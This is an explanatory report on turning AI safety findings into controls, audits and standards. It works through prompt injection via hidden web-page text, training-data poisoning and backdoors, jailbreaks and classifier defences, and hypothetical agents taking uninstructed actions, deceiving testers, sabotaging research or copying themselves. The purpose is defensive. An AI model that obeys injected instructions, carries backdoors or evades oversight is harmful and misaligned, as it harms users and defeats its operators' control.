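# Turning AI safety research into security controls, audits and industry standards

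## What findings, controls, audits and standards are

AI safety researchers study how AI systems cause harm and what reduces that harm. They mostly publish their results in papers and technical reports for other researchers. A company that builds or uses an AI system needs measures that engineers can put in place, customers can ask about and inspectors can check. Turning research results into such measures takes several steps, and the people at each step (scientists, engineers, auditors, officials, legislators) tend to use the same words in different ways. Following one example through all the steps helps to clarify what the words mean.

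In an attack that security researchers call *prompt injection*, someone puts instructions for an AI system in material the system will read. For example, a user might ask an assistant that can read web pages and send email from the user's account to compare hotel prices. One of the pages contains white text on a white background telling any AI system to forward the user's latest invoice to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words. Nothing in that stream reliably marks the request as an instruction and the page as material to read, so the model may follow the instructions on the page.

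A *finding* is a result of safety or security research, together with the assumptions under which the researchers obtained it. Suppose a university group builds 200 such pages and the assistant forwards the invoice on 60 of them. The group has found that attacks succeeded in 30 percent of attempts (the *attack success rate*) against one version of one model with one email tool. This finding is more precise than "the assistant is vulnerable", and it assumes attackers who wrote in English and knew nothing about the defences.

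A *control* is a stated measure that reduces a risk and whose presence and effect somebody can check. "Beware of untrusted web content" doesn't qualify, because nobody could tell whether a company had complied. "Once the assistant has read an outside page, it asks the user before it sends any message" does. (The research programme called AI control, which looks for ways to get useful work out of models that might be working against their operators, uses the word in another sense.)

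A *safeguard* is the technical measure that carries out a control. Here, it is the code that holds the message back and shows the user a button. The company might add a classifier, a smaller model that reads each page first and discards anything that looks like an instruction. A control can be written in a policy document without any code to carry it out, and an engineer can delete a safeguard without knowing which control it served.

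A *test* is a trial of a model or a safeguard under conditions that the tester writes down. People in AI more often call it an *evaluation*. Evaluators typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some test what the system can do, some look for bad behaviour, and others examine the company's safety procedures rather than the model.

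Examining procedures already comes close to an *audit*, which is an independent check of an organisation's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria. An auditor of the hotel assistant would ask for the written control, the code, records of the button at work and the test results, then give an opinion on whether they are consistent. Such opinions deserve widely varying degrees of confidence, which one proposal sorts into four "AI Assurance Levels". Even formal documents use the vocabulary loosely. When executives of six AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in September 2026, NPR reported that they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as if the two were interchangeable.

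A *standard* is a document in which a recognised body sets out how organisations in general should do something. Adopting it is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. A *law* binds a company whether or not the company agrees. The distinction is not sharp, because courts and insurers read voluntary documents too. In October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary practices on AI incidents. Lawyers predict in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* that these practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed its system reasonably.

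### Who acts at each step

A *developer* trains a model. A *deployer* uses or sells a system built on a model, usually one trained by someone else. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models, which are the most capable models at a given time. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US standards agency, and CAISI is its centre for AI testing and standards.

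| Step | Who mostly acts | What they hand on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Researchers at universities, nonprofits and AI companies; AISI | A paper or report with an attack, a success rate and assumptions |
| Control | Safety and security staff at developers and deployers; NIST | A written requirement |
| Safeguard | Engineers at developers and deployers | Running code, and records of what it did |
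| Test | In-house testers, outside evaluators, AISI, CAISSI | A measured result for one version of a system |
| Audit | Audit firms and specialist nonprofits | An opinion, judged against criteria |
| Standard | Standards bodies, with industry and NIST | A text that any organisation can adopt |
| Law | Legislators, then regulators and courts | A duty, with consequences for a breach |

The distinction between developer and deployer matters for the hotel assistant because only the developer can retrain the model to give less weight to instructions it reads in web pages, and only the deployer decides whether the assistant may send email and whether the button appears. The university group's finding doesn't establish which of them should act, and each has some reason to leave it to the other.

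Only a few dozen organisations worldwide work as outside evaluators, according to Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom. Evaluators also told NPR that no general standards govern how they work with the companies they assess or what their reports include, though several have voluntarily adopted a set of minimum conditions.

According to its official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, CAISSI writes guidelines with the rest of NIST, helps industry develop voluntary standards, and signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those relevant to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical weapons, and guards against foreign regulation of American technology that it considers burdensome. The description does not list any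 power to stop a company from releasing a model.

In the United States, industry usually leads the development of standards and NIST helps. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* reports that, for AI agents, NIST has taken on promoting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies.

The steps don't always follow the order of the table. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before deciding on a release. In such a cycle, developers rewrite the control after a bad test result. Legislators can also impose a duty before anyone has a good control for meeting it.

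### Why US documents now say "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives SI the meaning that US law already gives to artificial intelligence. It covers only non-statutory documents of the executive branch, so statutes keep the old terms, and agencies need not change earlier regulations, contracts or historical documents. The president also asked his science adviser to propose a new legal definition within 60 days, so the two terms could still come to mean different things.

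For now, "SI" and "AI" can be treated as synonyms, and "SI" in a federal title doesn't imply that the system is especially capable. Researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, but NIST's use of the term also covers much simpler software. Its project to adapt a general catalogue of security controls to AI (NIST calls each adaptation an overlay) is now titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. One of the uses it covers is "predictive SI", which would include a program that scores loan applications. Until 20 October 2026 the project had "Securing AI Systems" in its name, and its earlier drafts still do.

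The centre at NIST has had three names. In June 2025, the Commerce Secretary announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). Its current name, CAISSI, gained the second S with the switch to "Super Intelligence". NIST's news list contains both old and new names, and the same topic can appear under either. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, a NIST draft dated 24 November 2026, concerns what researchers elsewhere call AI uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, including dangerous things.

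### Safety and security

*Security* deals with harm that attackers cause, and *safety* with harm that comes from a system's own behaviour. Information security traditionally protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and NIST's overlays have the same goals. An assistant that confidently recommends a dangerous dose of medicine may leave all three intact. NIST's plans for incident response reflect this distinction. It is considering one part of its guidance for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

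The line is hardest to draw for *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, tried to draw it in their October 2026 practices. According to National Law Review, a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident. In what the agencies call an "SI control incident", the AI system is the source, and one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight the operator imposed. ("Control" here means human control over the agent.) An action counts as instructed if the direction came from the operator or from "any adversarial source". Prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition, because the attacker gave the instructions.

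Under this definition, if the hotel assistant forwards the invoice because an attacker's text told it to, the company has a security problem. If the assistant sends the invoice to a hotel unasked, against company rules, because that looked like the quickest way to get a discount, the company has a control incident, which is a safety problem. But a hotel's page might also innocently ask guests to email an old invoice as proof of an earlier stay, and the assistant might comply. The words on the page could match the attacker's exactly. On a plain reading of the definition, the classification depends on the intentions of whoever wrote them, which investigators may never find out.

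Tools bring AI safety and security together. An attacker who fools a chatbot without tools gets a bad answer, which a person still has to act on. An agent holds the user's permissions and acts directly, so a flaw in its behaviour, such as following stray instructions, gives the attacker a way in. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and identities may miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports. One likely reason is that the agent is using an account it is authorised to use. Participants added that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach several tools and services. When an agent exceeds its task and breaks into another company's system, the same event is a control incident for its operator and an ordinary cyberattack for the other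 company.

The confirmation button would help in all three versions of the invoice story, so an engineer can often ignore the distinction. A tester can't ignore it, because an attacker will look for a way around the button. For example, the attacker might get the assistant to write the invoice details into a web address and then open that address, which sends no email. Tests drawn only from past accidents might never try that.

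### Does it exist, is it operating, does it reduce the risk?

Someone who asks whether a company "has protection against prompt injection" may be asking whether a control exists, whether it is operating, or whether it reduces the risk. A yes to one question doesn't imply a yes to the next, and each requires a different kind of evidence.

An auditor reads the policy and looks at the code to establish that the control exists, but needs records to establish that it is operating. The records need to show whether the button appears for every user, in both the phone app and the browser, and whether it still appears after last week's update. If the deployer added a setting that approves all messages automatically because customers found the button annoying, the control exists but isn't operating for the customers who use that setting.

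It is hardest to establish whether the button reduces the risk. The button can appear every time and still achieve little, because users press it without reading or because attackers have moved to the web-address trick. Only trials with realistic attacks, and preferably realistic users, give evidence of its effect, and that evidence is limited. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR how difficult it is to make sure that results are informative beyond the settings of the test.

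In their October practices, the US agencies separate checking that controls function from checking that they are effective. Before restarting after an incident, an operator should confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms function. According to National Law Review, the operator should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. This is a sensible minimum, but it only covers an attack that has already happened, and a later attacker can use different wording.

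Some well-run tests answer none of the three questions. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and developers frequently give it models with weakened or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testing such models is the right way to learn what a model could do in the worst case, but it doesn't show whether the original safeguards work, so "government testing" of this kind is not proof that a product is protected.

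### Lost information and lost time

At each step, someone rewrites the previous result for a new reader and leaves out details. The 200 test pages become one sentence about asking the user. An auditor may shorten that to a line confirming that the company manages untrusted content. The drafters of a standard need a text that fits thousands of companies, so they may ask only for "appropriate measures". By then the text no longer mentions the model version, the email tool or the English-speaking attacker, and without those details nobody can tell whether the original finding applies to a particular system.

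Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, report that organisations face many overlapping and sometimes conflicting documents, which set objectives but give little detail on how to meet them. Researchers at their institute, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had earlier condensed 7,741 recommendations from 52 documents into 258. Much of the reduction presumably came from removing repetition, so the ratio doesn't measure how much content was lost, but it gives an idea of how much a deployer would otherwise have to read. To restore practical detail, Crichton and colleagues then collected more than 1,200 further resources.

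Turning research into guidance also takes time. The guide came out in April 2026, but its material was collected only up to late 2025. It describes itself as a snapshot because recommendations, especially detailed ones, go out of date as models and defences change. Official guidance can take even longer. According to MeriTalk, NIST's road map for AI incident response has no deadlines.

Research findings can lose both information and time on the way from paper to standard, and reducing one loss tends to increase the other. The rule "Ask the user before sending" will outlast several generations of models but leaves an engineer to work out most of the design. An engineer can apply an exact classifier setting directly, but it may be wrong after the next update. The central question is therefore which steps cause each loss, and whether anyone can reduce one without adding to the other.

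## Rewriting a research finding as a control

Turning a finding into a control takes five steps. The writer states the threat and the finding's assumptions, chooses where to intervene, writes the requirement, sets its parameters, and names the evidence of compliance and the person who must produce it.

For the hotel assistant, the threat is an outsider who can put text on a page that the assistant will read, and one assumption is that attackers write in English. The company could filter the page, get the developer to retrain the model, or have the email tool ask the user first. The choice depends mostly on what the company can change and what its customers will accept. If it chooses the email tool, the requirement is that the assistant must ask the user before sending a message. The control parameters include how long the rule applies after the assistant has read a page, and whether it covers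 calendar invitations as well as email. The evidence might be a log of every approval, and the owner might be the manager of the email tool.

### The parts of a control in NIST's catalogue

Organisations rarely need to write a control from nothing. SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind. It sorts them into families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control. (The code SI stands for "system and information integrity" and has nothing to do with super intelligence.)

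An entry in the catalogue starts with a *base control*. Under SI-10, for example, an organisation checks the validity of information that enters a system. *Enhancements*, which have a number in brackets, add stricter or more specific requirements. For example, SI-10(05) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. Many entries also contain blanks, which NIST calls *organisation-defined parameters*. In SI-10(05), the organisation fills in the sources it trusts and the formats it approves.

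The blanks help a control be both lasting and exact, because its wording can stay the same for years while the organisation updates the values. But two companies can report the same control and apply it very differently. One might trust ten suppliers, while the other trusts every website its crawler can reach.

A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives assessors three ways to check a control. They can examine documents, records and settings, interview the people responsible, and test a mechanism by running it and comparing the result with what should happen. To check SI-10(05), an assessor could read the list of trusted sources, ask staff how a source gets onto it, and submit a file from a source that isn't on the list. These checks can give good evidence that the control exists and operates, but they don't show whether a trusted source could pass on something harmful.

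An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. This can involve selecting controls, modifying them, adding guidance for a particular application and setting parameter values, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. An early sample for AI is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*, an annotated outline from January 2026. It is for organisations that use predictive AI, and its two examples are software that screens job applications and software that forecasts when a machine will break down.

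The outline contains 11 sample controls and lists nearly 50 more as candidates. It adds guidance to all 11 samples and sets a parameter in one, but leaves the wording of every requirement unchanged. It can be this brief because it is written for organisations that have already implemented NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems.

The control with the parameter is RA-05, vulnerability monitoring and scanning, whose base version leaves open how often to scan. The outline proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses based on a risk assessment. It also advises organisations to consider parts that ordinary scans may not cover, such as machine-learning libraries and model files.

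This is an improvement on a fixed monthly schedule, under which a model could change the day after a scan. But the interval is still left blank, and "significant" needs a definition. In one of NIST's examples, a company updates its hiring model after successful and unsuccessful hires. If every update counts as significant, the company has to scan after each round of hiring, but if no single update counts, the model could change a great deal between scans without anyone breaking the rule.

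RA-05 also shows the limits of adapting an existing control. Scanners mostly compare software with lists of known flaws, and those lists don't include harmful behaviour that a model has learned from its training data.

### Poisoned training data: the finding and its assumptions

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *data poisoning*, an attacker publishes documents written to teach the model something harmful. Often the attacker wants to create a *backdoor*, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a particular piece of text, called the *trigger*.

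*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training documents that are poisoned or only on their number. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, large models look fairly safe because they train on more text, so the attacker would have to write an unrealistic amount of it.

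The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. (A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training, not control parameters.) They trained each size on about 20 tokens, or word pieces, per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They ran every combination three times, which gave 72 models.

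Training on the poisoned documents made the models produce gibberish after the trigger. Gibberish does little harm, but researchers can measure it without training the model further. The team gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the outputs' *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable the text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

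The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect them. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that made an existing model switch from English to German, and again in fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training. There, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

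Anyone turning this finding into a control should first write down what the study didn't show. The researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they didn't test whether an attacker could get past a developer's filters. They also didn't check whether the backdoors survive *post-training*, which turns a raw model into an assistant. They did find that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They didn't look for the exact number of documents needed, which for this attack is between 100 and 250. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that making a model produce gibberish is very different from making it steal data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than frontier models. The result makes attacks on training data more plausible, but doesn't prove that 250 documents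 could teach a frontier model to steal data.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) filled part of the gap in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts when the trigger was ordinary text that came up naturally in users' requests, and on 10.5 percent when it was a rare string that the attacker had to plant.

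So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, at least in small models, and it can lead to a harmful action. But with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the agent produced the command on only 1.4 percent of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with 250 documents. Their number therefore applies to one simple backdoor, and it would be a mistake for a standard to treat it as the amount of poison that makes a model dangerous.

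In Hu and colleagues' tests, poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a normal capability test before release wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Filtering the training data is difficult because a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document, and the most effective of these documents read like ordinary prose. The researchers consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, for example by limiting its permissions or asking a person to confirm risky commands.

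The hotel company's confirmation button would therefore help here too, but it protects only that company's customers. The developer needs its own control for the training data.

### A percentage cap and a better control

Suppose the developer writes this rule: "Untrusted sources may supply at most 0.1 percent of the tokens in any training run." It sounds strict, and an auditor could check it.

The poisoned documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens. The attacker's share was therefore

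420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016 percent.

The cap allows 260 million untrusted tokens, about 620 times as many as the attacker needs. The same calculation for all four sizes gives the following figures.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents that fit under a 0.1 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
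| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

The rule allows more untrusted documents as models grow, while an attack still needs about the same number. If the pattern holds for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the cap would leave room for almost 24,000 separate attacks of this size. Lowering the percentage doesn't solve the problem. To keep the poison below 250 documents in the 13-billion-parameter run, the developer would have to accept fewer than 250 untrusted documents of any kind, which would rule out training on the open web.

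The cap gives some protection if the developer picks its few untrusted pages at random, because most of the attacker's pages will then be left out too. If the dataset takes one page in a thousand, an attacker who needs 250 pages in it would have to publish about 250,000. But this protection comes from the odds of selection, which are not part of the rule, and an attacker who works out what kind of page the developer prefers can improve those odds a lot.

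A better control counts documents and keeps track of who could have written them. One possible draft is:

1. For every document in a training run, the developer records the source, who could have written or edited the text, the date of collection and the checks that the document passed.
2. Documents that outsiders could have written wait in a holding area until they have passed automated screening. At most *50* documents with a common origin may leave it without human review.
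3. Before each run, staff who don't operate the screening add *250* harmless marked documents to the incoming data and count how many get through. They remove these before training.
4. The head of data collection signs the results. Staff repeat the count after any change to the sources, the screening or the size of the run, and at least every *six months*.

The values in italics are control parameters. The limit of 50 is half the number of documents that failed to create a backdoor in the 2025 study. That margin is a guess, because nobody has tested the same attack on a frontier model. With this limit, an attacker who needs 250 documents has to pass them off as the work of at least five unconnected publishers, or get some of them past a human reviewer. This makes the attack harder, but a patient attacker could still do it.

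The first rule requires developers to check who could have edited a text, because a respectable website may still carry an attacker's words. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text in Wikipedia, which would have poisoned about 0.27 percent of one widely used training dataset. That is roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough to poison the 13-billion-parameter model. A developer that only put Wikipedia on a list of trusted sources would miss this risk.

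The planted documents test whether the screening works. Even if it catches all 250, it could statistically still miss about 1 percent of such documents. At that rate, an attacker who submitted 25,000 would get about 250 through. The planted documents must also resemble a real attack, because catching obvious gibberish doesn't show that the screening would catch poison that reads like a technical manual.

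An assessor could use all three of NIST's methods on this draft: examine the records of origin, interview the people who release documents from the holding area, and watch a test with planted documents. Parts of the draft also fit controls already in the catalogue. The January outline lists provenance (SR-04) and trusted inputs (SI-10(05)) among its further candidates, so an overlay for developers could tailor those controls instead of adding a new one.

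The four rules omit some details of the finding, including gibberish, 13 billion parameters and post-training. A developer should therefore keep the list of assumptions next to the control, so that whoever reviews the limit of 50 knows where it came from and which new results would change it.

### RAND's five security levels

Controls can also begin with expert judgement. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) asked what it would take to keep someone from stealing a model's *weights*, essentially the learned numbers that make up the model. A thief who has them can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic and OpenAI had published policies in 2023 that set stronger safety requirements for more capable models. According to RAND, such policies did not yet include concrete security plans, and without a common reference, companies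 could disagree widely about how much security was enough.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined five classes of attacker by their skill and resources, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The experts rated how feasible each method was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each security level (SL) is the security needed to stop one class of attacker. RAND assigned each defence to the level for the weakest class of attacker that could feasibly use the method it guards against. Each level also includes the defences from the levels below it.

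| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying, an insider-threat programme |
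| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | Hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

Each level combines a goal (stop these attackers) with a list of measures that experts believed to be the minimum for reaching it. The link between the measures and the goal is a judgement, and it is firmer at some levels than at others. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND thought nobody could achieve SL5 at the time, and described its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime".

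The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from frontier developers, has since begun to turn the top level into a standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is an overlay on SP 800-53, so organisations already using that catalogue can see what they would have to add or change. The draft describes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts who spend years on one operation, a budget of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. Its requirements are often concrete. For example, it requires a physical limit, which an assessor can measure, on how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights, so that a thief who has defeated every other defence still can't copy them quickly.

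This conversion dropped some of RAND's caution. RAND defined SL5 as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. The Task Force's definition omits "be claimed to" and "most", so the system "could plausibly thwart" such operations. RAND's experts also rated only the theft of weights, and RAND expressly left out training-data poisoning. The new draft covers research secrets, software and training data as well, so the old ratings support only part of it. Thiergart and colleagues do list several doubts as open questions, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

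RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five classes of attacker to research ideas, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It defines separate "insight security levels" because a company might reasonably aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. A company that claims "we are at SL4" now needs to specify what it is protecting.

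It is harder to get a control adopted in law than in a voluntary draft. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) described AI companies' security commitments as voluntary and inconsistent. Only one of the arrangements it considered for the United States would bind every high-risk developer. That arrangement would need new legislation and a new institute, and would draw on NIST standards for AI developers that did not yet exist.

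Until then, a customer who hears that a developer has reached SL3 should ask which half of the definition the developer means. The developer may mean that it has put the listed measures in place, which an assessor can confirm from documents, interviews and equipment tests. Or it may mean that it believes it could stop a crime syndicate, which requires evidence from a failed attack on the system.

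### Findings without an agreed requirement

Thiergart and colleagues also mention the model itself as a possible attacker. A model whose goals conflict with its developer's could sabotage research, as a disloyal employee might, or copy itself to another computer. The draft notes that many defences against foreign states would also help against such a model, but it contains no measures specific to this threat.

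The finding "this model may be deceptive" shows why. A writer taking it through the five steps can state the threat and name places to intervene, but has trouble writing the requirement. "The model must not deceive anyone" doesn't specify whether flattery counts, or a bluff in a card game, or a confident answer that happens to be wrong. The writer could borrow NIST's format and require that "the rate of deceptive behaviour stays below an organisation-defined threshold". Similarly, under SA-15(01) in the January outline, organisations aren't expected to deploy models that miss quality metrics they have defined themselves. The deception requirement looks like a control, but there is no agreed way to measure the rate and no agreed threshold.

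Reliable evidence is also hard to get. Documents describe how the developer trained the model, which may differ from what the model learned. An interview with the model produces the kind of statement that is in doubt. Tests help only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a model that recognises a test may not. The poisoning experiments show a simple version of this difficulty. Hu and colleagues knew that their agents had a backdoor because they had put it there. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found the agents as capable and well behaved as the clean ones.

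Developers can already write controls for the model's surroundings. They can limit which tools the model may use, log its actions and require a person to approve dangerous ones. An assessor can check all of these controls, and they reduce the damage whether or not the model is deceptive. But a company that passes such an assessment has learned nothing about the model's honesty, and shouldn't list the result as evidence of it.

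The other option is to require research. Thiergart and colleagues do this for poisoned data and other hostile inputs, because nobody can yet reliably detect them when the attacker is skilled. Their draft requires developers to isolate incoming data and invest in better detection. An auditor can confirm that a company has spent the money, but nobody will know whether the spending has made any model safer until the research produces something the auditor can measure.

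## Putting a safeguard into service at an AI developer

Developers do have measurable safeguards against one kind of misuse, asking a model for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They train models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding *jailbreaks*, prompting techniques that get the model to answer anyway. Developers worry most about *universal* jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because someone without training could use one to get help with every step of a long process.

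A researcher can run a classifier on a few thousand stored conversations to show that it stops jailbreaks. That can be enough for a good paper, but to put the same classifier into service, a developer has to pay to run it on every conversation, keep it from delaying answers and limit how often it blocks harmless requests. The developer also has to connect it to every product that gives access to the model and find staff to handle the alerts that software can't settle.

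### How Constitutional Classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes two classifiers that guard a model against universal jailbreaks. The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons allow the model to explain school chemistry and list common medicines, but not to help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals.

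The researchers used a model without safety training to write permitted and prohibited questions and answers. They expanded this set by translating and rewording the examples, adding known jailbreak techniques, and prompting a model to invent new attacks. Then they trained language models as classifiers to tell the permitted examples from the prohibited ones. They included harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would learn not to flag ordinary questions.

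With this method, a developer that learns of a new danger can rewrite the rules and generate new examples using the same process, without waiting for real harmful conversations. Anyone can also read the rules to see what the classifiers are meant to block, although a trained classifier may not follow them exactly.

One classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. The system doesn't wait to check the finished answer, which would be simpler, because users of a chat product expect text to appear immediately.

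### From the prototype to Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first invited 405 people to try to jailbreak a prototype, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten prohibited questions. About 183 of them were active, and together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions that were at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product.

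Sharma and colleagues found that one report, which at first looked like a success, resulted from a fault in the code around the classifier. The software kept sending up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. A laboratory test of the classifier alone would have missed this.

For the next version, the researchers trained the classifiers from a smaller model, extended the list of permitted topics and reset the thresholds. These thresholds are control parameters, and lowering them catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless conversations. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86 percent to under 5 percent. They increased refusals of real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

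These figures describe a different system from the one that people had attacked for 3,000 hours, and nobody had yet shown that one system could both withstand determined attackers and refuse few harmless requests. The refusal figure is also rough, because 0.38 percent amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. It covers only the chemical-weapons rules. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's wider CBRN rules, the classifiers wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

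In May 2025, Anthropic began using classifiers of this type under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the requirements are meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to protect model weights from theft, which RAND's security levels were also designed to address. Claude Opus 4 was the first model released under them. Anthropic expected people to find new jailbreaks, so it also planned to detect successful ones and keep improving the defences. Its later safeguards plan adds more powerful classifiers that search for jailbreaks offline. Anthropic also gives some users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions on output.

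Anthropic said that the ASL-3 measures don't aim to stop misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons, jailbreaks that aren't universal, or requests for single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. If the hotel company from the earlier example built its assistant on an ASL-3 model, these measures wouldn't protect it against prompt injection.

### False alarms when harmful use is rare

Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a model, and 1,000 of them are harmful. A classifier detects 95 percent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It then produces

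1,000 × 0.95 = 950 true alerts and

99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, even though the classifier is right about 99.9 percent of harmless conversations. There are 100,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one, so a 0.1 percent error rate produces about 100 false alerts for each harmful conversation. Raising detection from 95 to 100 percent wouldn't help much, because it would add only 50 true alerts per 1,000 harmful conversations and remove no false ones.

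The consequences depend on what happens after an alert. If the system blocks the answer, about 100,000 people get an unjustified refusal. If a person takes five minutes to read each flagged conversation, the reviews take about 8,400 hours. A company with 100 million conversations a week would need 210 full-time reviewers. They would spend nearly all their time on harmless conversations and might start to dismiss alerts out of habit.

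A second stage can help in two ways. The developer can keep the first classifier as it is and send its alerts to a stricter one, or it can start with an oversensitive classifier that needs little compute and run a more compute-intensive one only on what the first flags. The table shows both with invented but plausible error rates. In the middle row, the second classifier confirms 95 percent of true alerts and 1 percent of false ones. In the last row, the first classifier flags 5.5 percent of all traffic, including 99 percent of harmful conversations. The second then confirms 96 percent of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest.

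| Set-up | Conversations the last classifier reads | Harmful conversations caught | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 100 million | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| The same classifier, then a stricter one | about 101,000 | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |
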